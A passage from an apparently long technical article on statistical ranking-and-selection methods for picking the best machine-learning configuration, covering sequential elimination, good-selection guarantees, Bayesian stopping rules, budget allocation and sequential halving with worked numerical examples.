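| 8 | 81.5 | 80.6 | – | 0.50 | 0.37 |

After five seeds, A, B and C average 81.0, 80.4 and 79.2. The differences between A and C have a sample variance of 1.25, so their margin is (1/10)(13.9 × 1.25 − 5) ≈ 1.24 points. C is 1.8 points behind A, so the developer eliminates it. For A and B, the variance is 1.0 and the margin is 0.89. B is 0.6 points behind A, so it stays in.

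The developer then runs A and B on one new seed at a time. A's lead shrinks over the next two seeds, but so does the margin. After the eighth seed, the lead of 0.50 exceeds the margin of 0.37, and she picks A, having used 21 runs. The margin for A and B would have reached zero at the 14th seed, so the comparison would have ended by then unless their averages were exactly equal.

### Where the constant comes from and how it limits the runs

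To derive η, Kim and Nelson first treat the running total as Brownian motion, a continuous random path with a steady drift. If the better configuration leads by at least δ and the true variance of the differences is s², the path leaves the triangle on the wrong side with probability at most ½exp(−h²S²/(2s²)), by a bound Fabian published in 1974. Checking only after whole runs, instead of continuously, cannot increase this probability.

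The estimate S² is random, so the next step is to average this bound over the chi-squared distribution of (n₀ − 1)S²/s². The result is ½(1 + 2η)^(−(n₀−1)/2), and setting it equal to α/(k − 1) gives the formula for η. As in Paulson's procedure, the error probabilities for the k − 1 rivals then add up to at most α.

The margin for a pair reaches zero after h²S²ᵢⱼ/δ² runs, so the developer can calculate the maximum number of runs as soon as the first stage ends. Goldsman and colleagues set this limit by rounding h²S²ᵢⱼ/δ² down for every pair and adding one to the largest result. If several configurations remain at the limit, they pick the one with the highest average.

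With 200 configurations, n₀ = 10 and α = 0.05, h² is about 39.7. If the differences between two configurations have a standard deviation of S = 2 points, comparing them takes at most about 159 runs of each at δ = 1 point and about 15,900 at δ = 0.1. This maximum also depends on the first-stage size n₀, as the following table shows for 200 configurations, S = 2 and δ = 1.

| First-stage runs each (n₀) | h² | Maximum runs each | First-stage total |
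|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,978 | 15,913 | 600 |
| 5 | 174 | 698 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 39.7 | 159 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 23.3 | 94 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 80 | 6,000 |

Three runs per configuration, a common number in machine learning, would make KN almost useless here. Twenty runs per configuration reduce the maximum considerably, but the developer then needs 4,000 runs in total before eliminating any configuration.

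Most comparisons end well before the maximum. Hong and Nelson (2007) note that sequential procedures stop sooner than Rinott's when the rivals are not all exactly δ behind the best. Kim and Nelson looked for the inventory policy with the lowest monthly cost, using δ = $1,000 and n₀ = 10. KN found the best policy with 232 observations, while Rinott's procedure with an initial screening step found it with 588. Most of the difference came from the two cheapest policies, whose true costs were about $1,400 apart. KN separated them after 98 observations of each, whereas the two-stage procedure had already fixed its sample sizes at 209 and 349.

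Rinott's procedure can still be the better choice for a developer with many machines, because she can start all the second-stage runs at once. With KN, she has to wait for each round of results to find out which configurations to run again. If a training run takes a week, 98 rounds would take almost two years.

### What the guarantee assumes

KN promises a PCS of at least 1 − α under these conditions:

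- The scores are normally distributed. More precisely, the scores of all k configurations in one round form a vector with a joint normal distribution.
- These vectors are independent from one round to the next. Scores within a round may be correlated.
- Every round has the same distribution. A change to the training code or the test set halfway through would violate this.
- The best configuration leads the second best by at least δ. How KN performs in near-ties is a separate question.

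Goldsman and colleagues report that moderate departures from normality do little harm, but that performance deteriorates seriously when one configuration's observations depend on each other. A developer would create this dependence by treating successive checkpoints of one training run as replications. The checkpoints share a seed and tend to resemble each other, so S² would be too small and KN would stop too early. Ramamohan, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Simulation Optimization for Tuning Machine Learning Method Hyperparameters*, also had to consider whether observations were independent when they applied KN to reshuffled training data.

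Skewed scores cause a different problem, because the sample mean and variance are then no longer independent. Goldsman compared airline reservation systems by their time to failure, which has a long right tail. He averaged the simulated times in batches of 20 and treated each average as one observation, since averages are closer to normal. The study took about 40,000 simulations, and few developers could run 20 training runs for each observation. Nelson's alternative estimates the probability of a good pick by resampling the observed scores, without assuming normality. On his four failure-prone designs, it used 650 replications of each, a total similar to Rinott's. It too needs a large first stage, because it can otherwise stop prematurely.

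Occasional failed runs are worse than ordinary skewness. Suppose A usually scores about 81 but has a 2% chance of failing and scoring zero on each run, while B always scores about 80. Apart from the failures, both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A's true mean is 0.98 × 81 ≈ 79.4, so B is better by about 0.6 points. Now run KN with δ = 0.5, α = 0.05 and n₀ = 10. There is an 82% chance that none of A's first ten runs fails, in which case A leads by about a point, the differences vary little and KN eliminates B immediately. KN therefore picks the wrong configuration about 80% of the time, despite a nominal error rate of 5%.

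If one of the ten runs does fail, S² rises to about 660 and the maximum to nearly 16,000 runs of each configuration. The developer could instead compare the average scores of completed runs and report the failure rate separately. But KN would then be selecting for the highest true mean among completed runs, and A would be the correct choice.

When neither normality nor independence is plausible, Kim and Nelson consider it "largely hopeless" to prove a guarantee for a finite sample. The available proofs apply in the limit as the sample size grows.

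### Why not stop when a t-test becomes significant?

A simpler rule is to run A and B on one new seed at a time, perform a t-test after each, and stop when the result is significant at the 5% level, but this raises the false positive rate above 5%. The 5% applies to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. If A and B are identical, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, even if σ is known, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. This happens because a result is significant when the running total of differences after r seeds exceeds a fixed multiple of √r, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, a total with no drift will eventually do so.

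The rule can also pick the worse configuration when there is a real difference. If the gap is small compared with the noise, the noise can produce a significant result in either direction before the gap has a noticeable effect. As the gap shrinks, the chance that the test stops in favour of the worse configuration approaches one half.

KN avoids this problem by making its margin depend on δ. Take two configurations with independent scores, σ = 2 for each and n₀ = 10, and suppose the first stage has estimated the variance correctly. After 20 runs of each, a two-sided t-test requires a lead of about 1.3 points, whatever difference the developer cares about. KN requires a lead of 0.7 points if δ = 1, but 12 points if δ = 0.1. With δ = 1, KN can use a smaller margin than the t-test at this stage because its error calculation covers the whole sequence of checks and assumes that the better configuration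 is at least 1 point better.

Like Bechhofer's procedure, KN picks a winner even when A and B are identical, so its pick does not show that the difference is statistically significant.

Nelson's subset procedure uses t-based comparisons corrected for the number of configurations. It keeps the best configuration with the promised probability when the analyst applies it once. Nelson warns against adding replications and reapplying the procedure until only one configuration remains, because the correction does not account for repeated testing and so no longer controls the overall error.

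## Good selection: guarantees when several configurations are nearly tied

The PCS guarantees of Bechhofer, Rinott, and Kim and Nelson do not apply in the indifference zone, where the top configurations are nearly tied. A developer may be happy with any of these configurations, but the guarantees do not rule out the procedure picking a much worse one.

The probability of good selection, or PGS, covers this case. Call a configuration good if its true mean is less than δ below the highest. Then

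PGS(μ) = P(the procedure picks a good configuration, when the true means are μ),

and a PGS guarantee has the form PGS(μ) ≥ 1 − α for every arrangement of means. Ma and Henderson (2017) equate this with what bandit researchers call "probably approximately correct", or PAC, selection. "Probably" refers to 1 − α and "approximately" to δ.

A configuration exactly δ behind the best counts as bad. This matters because in Bechhofer's least favourable arrangement, every rival is exactly δ behind. If those rivals counted as good, any selection would be correct in that arrangement.

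| Goal | Arrangements of means covered | What the procedure picks with probability at least 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| PCS everywhere | All | The best configuration |
| PCS in the preference zone | Those where the best leads by at least δ | The best configuration |
| PGS everywhere | All | A configuration less than δ below the best |

A guarantee on the probability of correct selection (PCS) that holds everywhere implies the same guarantee on the probability of good selection (PGS), because the best configuration is always good. A PGS guarantee that holds everywhere implies a PCS guarantee in the preference zone, because the best configuration is the only good one there.

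A procedure that guarantees PGS whatever the true means are does not necessarily guarantee PCS. With two configurations, σ = 2 and δ = 1, Bechhofer's procedure runs each configuration 22 times, and its PGS is at least 95% whatever the true gap is. At a gap of 0.1 points, both configurations are good, so the PGS is 100%, but the PCS is only 57%. The continuity argument that no fixed number of runs can guarantee PCS for every gap does not apply to PGS, because either pick is acceptable when the gap is between −δ and δ.

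### The case for PGS

Eckman and Henderson argue that PGS should replace the classical guarantee as the main goal, because real problems often lie in the indifference zone. Suppose the true means of ten configurations are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best then leads the runner-up by at least 1 point only about 15% of the time. With 100 configurations, this falls to about 5%.

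A tuning search makes near-ties even more likely because, as it progresses, it concentrates on promising candidates whose true means are increasingly alike. A developer who applies a selection procedure to the resulting candidates therefore has little reason to expect a clear winner. She also can't check whether the best one leads by δ, because that would require knowing the true means.

In the classical guarantee, δ should be the largest loss the developer would accept, but it also determines which problems the guarantee covers. A developer who would accept a loss of 1 point might choose δ = 0.25 to make it more plausible that the best configuration leads by at least δ. Under Bechhofer's formula, this would require 16 times as many runs as δ = 1. With a PGS guarantee, she can set δ to 1 point.

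Eckman and Henderson (2018) add in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* that a simulation only approximates the real system, so the best simulated design may not be the best in practice. Insisting on the single best configuration makes little sense when the measurements are only a proxy for what the user wants.

### A procedure that fails near a tie

A procedure that can find the best configuration when its rivals are clearly worse may do worse when some of the rivals are good too. Eckman and Henderson proved this with a deliberately odd procedure. It runs every configuration n = ⌈2(h + r)²σ²/δ²⌉ times, where h is Bechhofer's constant and r is an additional margin. If the highest average leads the second highest by more than rσ√(2/n), the procedure picks the leader. Otherwise it discards the top two and picks at random from the rest.

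With ten configurations, σ = 2, δ = 1, α = 0.05 and r = 2, the procedure runs each configuration 157 times and requires a lead of about 0.45 points. If the true lead is at least 1 point, the additional runs ensure that the best configuration's average leads by more than the required amount at least 95% of the time, so the classical guarantee holds.

Suppose two configurations tie for best and the other eight are 10 points worse. The top two averages are within 0.45 points of each other about 95% of the time, and the procedure then picks one of the eight worse configurations. Its PGS is below 5%, compared with 20% for choosing at random. With a larger r and wide enough gaps, the PGS can be arbitrarily close to zero while the classical guarantee still holds.

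### When the classical guarantee is enough

Nobody would use that procedure in practice. Many ordinary procedures with the classical guarantee also have the PGS guarantee. The proof is short for procedures that sample the configurations independently, keep all of them to the end and pick the one with the highest average.

Start with any arrangement μ. Create a second arrangement μ* by lowering every good configuration except the best until it is exactly δ below the best. Leave the best configuration and all the bad ones unchanged. The best now leads by at least δ, so the classical guarantee applies to μ*. Let B be the set of configurations that are bad in μ. Then

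PGS(μ) ≥ P(the best has a higher average than everything in B, under μ)
= P(the best has a higher average than everything in B, under μ*)
≥ P(the best has a higher average than every rival, under μ*)
≥ 1 − α.

The first line holds because no bad configuration can have the highest average if the best configuration's average is higher than all of theirs. Another good configuration may have an even higher average, but picking it is also a good selection. The equality holds because the best configuration and each configuration in B have the same true mean under μ as under μ*, and the other configurations don't affect their averages.

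This proof covers Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures, so Bechhofer's procedure has a PGS guarantee in the earlier example with one rival 0.3 points behind the best and eight others 10 points behind, without additional evaluations. The proof also works for some procedures that use the same seeds for every configuration, since it only requires that changing one configuration's true mean leaves the joint distribution of the other configurations' averages unchanged. Eckman and Henderson extend it to a 1957 procedure by Sobel and Huyett for success-or-failure observations, such as test questions marked right or wrong.

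### Why elimination breaks the proof

In Paulson's procedure and KN, an eliminated configuration has no final average to compare, and its true mean affects which other configurations remain and how many runs they get. The equality in the proof therefore does not hold for these procedures.

Suppose A, B and C have true means of 81.0, 80.1 and 79.9, and δ = 1, so A and B are good and C is bad. B might eliminate A by chance, and C might then eliminate B. KN's error calculation limits the chance that C eliminates A, which leads C by more than δ, but not the chance that C eliminates B, which leads C by only 0.2 points. This problem doesn't arise in the preference zone, where every rival is at least δ worse than the best configuration, because a wrong pick requires one of those rivals to eliminate the best.

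Another possible proof assumes that improving one configuration never makes a different one more likely to win. Under that assumption, lowering the good configurations one at a time could only reduce the PGS, so the classical guarantee would again be enough. In 1994, Hayter showed that the assumption can fail even for a natural two-stage procedure. The procedure runs three configurations a few times each, eliminates the one with the lowest average, runs the other two many more times, and picks the one with the higher overall average.

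For instance, A, B and C might have true means of 81, 80 and 76, with σ = 2, four runs each in the first stage and 1,000 more for each survivor. A almost always survives the first stage and then wins. If C improves to 79.5, A finishes last in the first stage and is eliminated about 8% of the time, and B then beats C in the long second stage. Improving the worst configuration therefore raises B's chance of winning from almost zero to about 8%, although B has not changed.

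Hayter's example rules out one method of proof but doesn't show that the two-stage procedure lacks a PGS guarantee. Eckman and Henderson proved that a weaker condition would be enough. Under this condition, improving a configuration must never make the procedure more likely to pick something worse than that configuration. Hayter's example doesn't violate it, because B is still better than C. The weaker condition is also difficult to verify for procedures that eliminate configurations.

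Kim and Nelson's 2001 paper included a proof that KN has a PGS guarantee. Eckman and Henderson report that this proof is incorrect, as is a similar one that Pichitlamken and colleagues published in 2006. Eckman and Henderson's 2018 tutorial lists as an open question whether KN and Paulson's procedure have the guarantee. No corrected proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since. KN may still make good selections at the promised rate when configurations are nearly tied, but developers have no theorem to cite for that.

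Other procedures do have a proof:

- Widening the boundaries of Paulson's procedure provides a PGS guarantee, but Eckman and Henderson consider the resulting procedures excessively conservative. Edwards (1987), in *Extended-Paulson Sequential Selection*, also started from Paulson's method and obtained a stronger confidence statement than the classical one. In the limit his procedure needs no larger samples, but it assumes that all the configurations have the same known variance.
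- *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) combines elimination with a version of Rinott's procedure. Unlike KN, its elimination rule doesn't assume that the best configuration leads by δ. If the best survives the elimination stages, the last stage picks a configuration within δ of it with high probability.
- Ma and Henderson avoid elimination altogether. Their "envelope" procedure maintains an upper and a lower confidence limit for every configuration. It stops once the leader's lower limit is higher than every rival's upper limit minus δ. As long as the limits are correct, no rival can then be δ or more better than the leader.

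Procedures that compare configurations in pairs tend to take longest when the configurations are nearly tied, which is when the choice matters least. Eckman and Henderson leave open whether every procedure that guarantees a probability of good selection (PGS) must have this drawback, or whether it comes from designing procedures around the indifference zone.

### The bandit route

Bandit researchers usually prove PGS directly, without using the preference zone. The simplest example is an algorithm that Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour called "Naive". It assumes that every score lies between 0 and 1, observes each configuration

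n = (2/δ²) ln(2k/α)

times and picks the highest average.

The proof bounds the probability that a bad configuration finishes ahead of the best. Because a bad configuration is at least δ worse, this can happen only if its own average is at least δ/2 too high or the best configuration's average is at least δ/2 too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is off by at least δ/2 in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2n(δ/2)²), which equals α/(2k) for this n. A particular bad configuration therefore beats the best with probability at most 2 × α/(2k) = α/k. There are at most k − 1 bad configurations, so by the union bound, which adds up their probabilities, the probability that any of them beats the best is less than α.

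If each observation is the result on one test question, δ = 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. For ten configurations and α = 0.05, the formula then gives 119,830 observations of each configuration. Bechhofer's formula with σ = 0.5 gives about 29,200.

Bechhofer's procedure already guarantees PGS, but the additional observations make the guarantee hold for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, without an estimate of σ. Part of the increase comes from a wasteful step in the proof, which treats the errors of the two averages separately. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the averages gives n = ln((k − 1)/α)/δ², or 51,930. Avoiding the normality assumption therefore multiplies the number of observations by about 1.8, and treating the errors separately accounts for the rest of the increase.

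A standard deviation of 0.5 is also the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1. For questions marked right or wrong, it occurs when accuracy is 50%. At 90% accuracy, σ is 0.3 and Bechhofer's formula requires only about 10,500 observations, but the Naive algorithm still requires 119,830. With samples this large, the averages are close to normal, so the Naive algorithm's guarantee for arbitrary distributions adds little. That guarantee is more useful when observations are few or when σ is hard to estimate, for example because failures are rare.

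Even-Dar and colleagues also prove PGS guarantees for their algorithms that eliminate configurations in stages. They can do this because the scores have a known range, which limits the error in every average, including the averages of good configurations that are not the best.

### How bad are the bad picks?

A PGS guarantee with α = 0.05 doesn't limit how bad the picks can be in the other 5% of cases. With δ = 1, two procedures could both have a PGS of 95% even if one's bad picks are 1.2 points below the best and the other's are 20 points below. If their good picks have zero loss, the average loss is 0.06 points for the first procedure and 1 point for the second.

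The expected opportunity cost, or EOC, measures this average loss:

EOC(μ) = E[highest true mean − true mean of the pick].

Bandit researchers call the same quantity simple regret. Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2005), in *New Developments in Ranking and Selection*, think it makes more sense for business decisions than counting correct picks. For two configurations, it is the gap multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one. With Bechhofer's 22 runs each and σ = 2, it peaks at about 0.10 points, when the true gap is about 0.45 points. Beyond that gap, the loss from each mistake is larger, but mistakes become so rare that the average loss falls. Eckman and Henderson leave open how severe bad picks are for procedures with a PGS guarantee in general.

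A limit on EOC also puts a limit on bad selections. Every bad pick costs at least δ, so EOC is at least δ × (1 − PGS), and therefore

PGS ≥ 1 − EOC/δ.

To prove a PGS of 95% with δ = 1 in this way, the developer needs an EOC of at most 0.05 points. The bound is often loose. In the first example, where A and B had a true gap of 0.5 points and three runs each, the average loss was 0.14 points. The bound gives a PGS of at least 86% for δ = 1, but the PGS is 100% because both configurations are within a point of the best.

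### Posterior PGS

Eckman and Henderson (2022), in *Posterior-Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Ranking-and-Selection Procedures*, study Bayesian versions of PGS and EOC, which combine the developer's prior with the data that she has actually collected. The posterior PGS of configuration i is

P(μᵢ ≥ μⱼ − δ for every rival j | data).

In the earlier example with a flat prior, which treats every gap as equally plausible, the developer was only 57% sure that A was better after it led by 0.1 points with 22 runs each. But A's posterior PGS for δ = 1 is about 97%, so she can be fairly sure that A is less than a point below the best configuration.

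The posterior PGS is practical to calculate for many configurations. If the scores are normal and both the runs and the prior beliefs are independent across configurations, it reduces to a single integral:

∫ fᵢ(w) ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ Fⱼ(w + δ) dw.

Here fᵢ is the posterior density of configuration i's true mean, and Fⱼ(x) is the posterior probability that configuration j's true mean is at most x. Under the usual uninformative prior, each posterior is a t distribution centred on that configuration's sample mean. Eckman and Henderson calculated the integral for as many as 10,000 configurations with reasonable effort.

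The developer can recalculate the posterior PGS after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 95% for some configuration. Repeated checks don't invalidate it, because it depends only on the prior and the data. If one developer stops after 12 runs because A is ahead, and another with the same prior had planned 12 runs from the start, the same scores give them the same posterior. Statisticians call this the Stopping Rule Principle, and some dispute it. The posterior also remains valid if the developer uses the results so far to choose which configuration to run next.

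With two configurations, σ = 2, δ = 1 and the same flat prior, she would stop after six runs of each if one led by a full point, and after 22 at the latest. This saves runs compared with Bechhofer's procedure, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds for every set of true means. If A is better by exactly 1 point and she checks after every pair of runs, she has a 5% chance of stopping and choosing B after the first pair, and later checks add to that risk. The Bayesian guarantee is that at least 95% of her picks will be good when averaged over many problems whose true means follow the prior.

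The developer could also stop when the posterior EOC falls below a threshold β. Eckman and Henderson consider β = δ × α reasonable, which gives 0.05 points when δ = 1 and α = 0.05. Branke and colleagues compared stopping rules on simulated problems, repeating each test 100,000 times, and judged them by the frequentist criteria, including how closely each procedure met its stated target. The EOC rule was the easiest to control and usually the most efficient. Rules based on posterior PGS could be more efficient on randomly generated problems, but their actual error rates were harder to predict. KN++, an updated version of KN, was usually somewhat less efficient and very difficult to control.

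These methods also depend on assumptions about how the configurations are related. The standard independent prior treats them as unrelated, so results from one hyperparameter setting provide no information about similar settings. Sharing seeds across configurations correlates their results. If those correlations are unknown and the developer uses the usual uninformative prior, each configuration needs at least as many runs as there are configurations, so 100 configurations would take at least 10,000 runs. Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, developed a Bayesian procedure for shared seeds that used fewer simulations than KN++ in their tests. It relies on an approximate posterior, and their evidence that its errors stay below the target comes from experiments.

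A confident prior can end the evaluation after little or no testing. Suppose a developer believes that the gap between two training recipes is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For δ = 1, each recipe then has a posterior PGS of about 98% before she runs either, so the stopping rule is already met and she picks one. If one recipe contains a bug that lowers its score by 10 points, she has an even chance of choosing it.

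## Spending a fixed budget of evaluations

Hong and colleagues point out that when a fixed budget runs out, the developer can always pick the configuration with the highest average, so the problem is how to divide the evaluations among the configurations. In general, she has no guarantee on the probability of choosing the wrong configuration, because it depends on the unknown gaps between the configurations' true averages.

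Most fixed-budget procedures guarantee consistency, meaning that if one configuration has the highest true mean, the probability of picking it approaches one as the budget grows. Splitting the budget equally also guarantees this, so consistency is a weak reason to prefer one procedure to another.

The developer can usually do better than an equal split by adjusting the split as results arrive. Hong and colleagues treat this problem as a dynamic programme, in which the value of the next run depends on how she will use the later ones. Because the programme is very hard to solve exactly, many procedures instead aim for the split that would be best if the true means and noise levels were known.

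### Optimal computing budget allocation

The best-known division of this kind is optimal computing budget allocation, or OCBA, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the mid-1990s. Let b be the best configuration, Δᵢ its lead over rival i, and Nᵢ the number of runs of configuration i. OCBA sets

Nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ/Δᵢ)² for every rival i, and

N_b = σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where the sum covers the rivals.

The standard error of a rival's average is σᵢ/√Nᵢ, so under the first rule every rival trails the leader by the same number of its own standard errors. If two rivals are equally noisy and one is half as far behind, it gets four times as many runs as the other. The second rule gives the leader extra runs because an error in its average affects every comparison. If the leader and nine rivals are equally noisy and the rivals are equally far behind, the leader gets three times as many runs as each rival.

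Suppose all configurations have the same noise and the two rivals are 1 and 4 points behind the leader. The first rule gives the rivals runs in the ratio 1 to 1/16, and the second gives the leader √(1 + 1/256) ≈ 1.002 on the same scale. The leader therefore gets about 48.5% of the runs, the close rival 48.4% and the distant one 3%.

In practice the developer has to estimate the gaps and noise levels as she goes:

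1. Run every configuration a few times.
2. Calculate the averages and sample variances, and treat the current leader as the best.
3. Put these estimates into the two rules to get a target for each configuration.
4. Give the next run, or batch of runs, to the configurations furthest below their targets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget is gone, then pick the highest average.

### How fast the error falls

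In *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization* (2004), Glynn and Juneja studied how quickly the probability of a wrong pick falls as the budget grows, when each configuration's share of the budget is fixed in advance. Large-deviations theory concerns the probabilities of rare events, such as a long series of runs giving a misleading average. With a total budget of T runs, the error probability eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−ΓT), where the rate Γ depends on the shares.

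For normal noise, Γ follows from the comparison of two averages. If configuration i gets a share wᵢ of the budget, the difference between its average and the leader's has variance (σ_b²/w_b + σᵢ²/wᵢ)/T. The probability that a normal variable falls more than z standard deviations below its mean shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so rival i overtakes the leader with an exponent of

Δᵢ² / (2(σ_b²/w_b + σᵢ²/wᵢ)).

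Γ is the smallest of these exponents, because with a large enough budget nearly all wrong picks involve the rival whose error probability falls most slowly. The best shares therefore make all the rivals' exponents equal. If they were unequal, the developer could raise Γ by moving runs from rivals with larger exponents to those with the smallest. The condition for the leader is the same as OCBA's second rule. OCBA's first rule approximates the equal-exponent condition by leaving out the leader's own noise, σ_b²/w_b. With only two configurations, the best shares are proportional to their standard deviations, so equally noisy configurations should get equal shares.

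The next table compares three ways to divide a budget of 60 runs in the example with rivals 1 and 4 points behind and σ = 2. The last column shows how many additional runs eventually reduce the error probability tenfold.

| Division | Runs of the best | Runs of the close rival | Runs of the distant rival | Error with 60 runs | Runs per tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.7% | 111 |
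| OCBA | 29 | 29 | 2 | 3.1% | 76 |
| Highest exponent | 30 | 29 | 1 | 5.1% | 75 |

OCBA nearly halves the error of the equal split, which would need about 84 runs to do as well. The division with the highest exponent is hardly better than an equal split at this budget, because the distant rival's single run is too often lucky. It beats OCBA only at much larger budgets, and even then by a tiny margin. A higher exponent therefore doesn't guarantee a better result at the budget a developer has.

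### When the developer has to learn the division

The exponent applies when the analyst knows the true means and variances before the first run. Many procedures estimate these values and steer the allocation towards the ideal shares. Although the shares provably converge to the ideal ones, *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Li and Wan, 2026) proves that the error often does not fall exponentially.

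Their main result assumes independent normal scores with unknown variances. Any consistent procedure whose shares converge to the ideal ones, whatever the true means and variances, has an exponent of zero. Its error probability still approaches zero, but more slowly than any exponential. This holds with only two configurations and for any final selection rule.

The rule for the leader causes this. Suppose an inferior configuration's first few scores happen to be high and almost identical. The procedure then takes it for a leader with very little noise and gives it few runs. If its estimated standard deviation is 0.1 points and every rival's is 2 points, it gets at most 5% of the budget, so the procedure is slow to collect the runs that would correct the mistake.

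Li and Wan make this precise by comparing the real problem with an imaginary one, in which the inferior configuration is the best and has a tiny standard deviation s. In the imaginary problem, the procedure gives that configuration a share of the budget roughly proportional to s. Each run of the configuration provides information proportional to about ln(1/s) for telling the two problems apart, so the information per unit of budget is about s × ln(1/s), which approaches zero as s does. A procedure that picks this configuration in the imaginary problem on so little evidence must sometimes pick it in the real one too, where it is the wrong choice, and the probability of this error cannot fall exponentially as the budget grows.

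Knowing the variances sometimes helps. With normal scores and known variances, the probability of a wrong choice can fall exponentially with the budget if all the true means differ, but not if two inferior configurations tie. In that case, unlucky early scores can put the best configuration below both of them, and the procedure may then spend nearly the whole budget on separating the two. When test questions are marked right or wrong, a model that has answered almost everything correctly so far also appears to have almost no noise, and the probability of a wrong choice does not fall exponentially for any number of configurations.

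Reserving part of the budget for an equal split fixes this. Wu and Zhou showed in 2018 that OCBA's error probability again falls exponentially if its initial sample grows in proportion to the budget. Li and Wan prove that combining equal sampling with steering can also beat an equal split of the whole budget. For three normal configurations with true means of 1, 0 and 0 and a variance of 1, the error probability falls with an exponent of 1/12 under the equal split and zero under steering alone. Using a small fraction λ of the budget for steering and the rest for equal sampling raises the exponent to (1 + λ/2)/12. How small λ must be depends on the true means, which the developer does not know.

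Their simulations agree with the theory. In one, three configurations had true means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and a variance of 0.5, which the procedures had to estimate. OCBA and two similar procedures started with two runs of each configuration, and their measured exponents fell towards zero as the budget grew to 2,400 runs. When the same procedures started by splitting half the budget equally among the configurations, their exponents were about 0.21 at 2,400 runs, compared with 0.17 for an equal split of the whole budget and 0.22 for an analyst who knew the true means and variance.

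These differences concern extremely rare errors. An exponent of 0.17 at 2,400 runs means an error probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which no developer needs to improve. Li and Wan stress that their analysis applies in the limit of large budgets and does not contradict the good results that such procedures have had with ordinary budgets. The mechanism still matters for small budgets, because a short initial stage can badly underestimate the standard deviation. The estimate is less than a tenth of the true value about 8% of the time with two initial runs, but practically never with ten.

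### Halving the field

A simpler approach avoids estimating variances altogether. Sequential halving divides the budget equally between rounds and discards the worse half of the configurations after each round:

1. Divide the budget T by the number of rounds, which is log₂ k rounded up.
2. Split the round's budget equally among the surviving configurations.
3. Update every survivor's average.
4. Discard the half with the lowest averages, rounding down if the number is odd.
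5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one configuration is left.

With eight configurations and 96 runs, there are three rounds of 32 runs each.

| Round | Configurations | New runs each | Total runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 28 |

The two finalists get 28 runs each, compared with 12 under an equal split. This reduces the error probability from about 11% to about 3% if σ is 2 points, one rival is 1 point behind the best, and the other six are 4 points behind. The runs in a round can happen in parallel, so a developer with enough machines waits for only three sets of results.

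Sequential halving does have a guarantee for a finite budget. Karnin, Koren and Somekh, who introduced it in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013), proved that for scores between 0 and 1 the error probability is at most

3 log₂k × exp(−T / (8H log₂k)),

where H is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² when i numbers the configurations from best to worst. A developer cannot calculate H without knowing the gaps, so the bound doesn't tell her how reliable a particular pick is. It is also loose. Take eight models, one of them 5 percentage points behind the best and the other six 20 points behind. The bound requires about 100,000 answers to test questions for an error probability of 5%. If the best two models have accuracies near 50%, a normal approximation suggests that about 1,900 answers would do.

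### Why half-trained models are different

Developers often use the same scheme to save training time. They train many configurations briefly, discard the worst, and continue training the others. This version is usually called successive halving. A larger budget means training the same run for longer, whereas in sequential halving it means more independent runs.

The difference matters because a half-trained model has a different true mean from a fully trained one. Suppose A learns more slowly than B because of a lower learning rate. After ten passes through the training data, A's true mean is 74.5 and B's is 75.0. After a hundred, A's is 81 and B's is 80. If σ is 1 point and the developer compares them after ten passes with three runs each, A is ahead 27% of the time. With thirty runs each, A is ahead only 3% of the time. More runs reduce the noise but not the bias in the early ranking,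 so they make the developer more confident in B, which is the worse configuration after full training.

Longer training reduces this bias. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2016), Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving finds the best configuration if the budget is large enough. Roughly, each inferior configuration must train until its score and the best configuration's score can each change by less than half the final gap between them. Developers seldom know how much training that takes.

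Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues developed soon afterwards, runs successive halving several times, varying the number of starting configurations and how long each trains before the first cut. Suppose the longest training is 81 passes through the data and each round keeps a third of the configurations. One run starts with 81 configurations and trains each for a single pass before discarding any. At the other extreme, a run trains five configurations for all 81 passes and discards none early. The other runs fall in between, and the developer picks the best result overall. This limits the damage when early scores are misleading, but takes several times as much training as one run of successive halving. Hyperband normally trains each configuration only once, so seed-to-seed noise also affects its final pick.

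Testing a fully trained model on a random subset of a test set does not create this bias. The average score on the subset has the same expected value as the average over all the questions, so adding questions does bring the estimate closer to the true value.

### FIESTA: seeds and data splits

Moss and colleagues applied sequential halving to twelve models that judge the opinion a sentence expresses about a target, such as the food in a restaurant review. Every evaluation used a new random seed and a new random division of the data. Over 10,000 repetitions with a budget of 204 evaluations each, sequential halving picked the best model 99% of the time and an equal split picked it 85% of the time. Their formula gives each of the two finalists 54 evaluations, compared with 17 under the equal split.

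The bound for sequential halving applies here because the scores lie between 0 and 1, but the 99% is a frequency measured on one task. Several of the twelve models were deliberately weakened versions of others, which made some eliminations easy.

For developers who want a stated level of confidence, the FIESTA software also offers top-two Thompson sampling. It updates the probability that each model is the best, draws two different models according to those probabilities, and evaluates one of the two at random. With eight of the models, it reached 95% confidence after 130 evaluations on average, compared with 281 when evaluations were divided equally among the models. The confidence is Bayesian and assumes normally distributed scores. The pick was correct in all 500 repetitions. A related method that chose eight evaluations at a time, to suit parallel machines, needed 315 on average, more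 than equal allocation did.

### Choosing among language models

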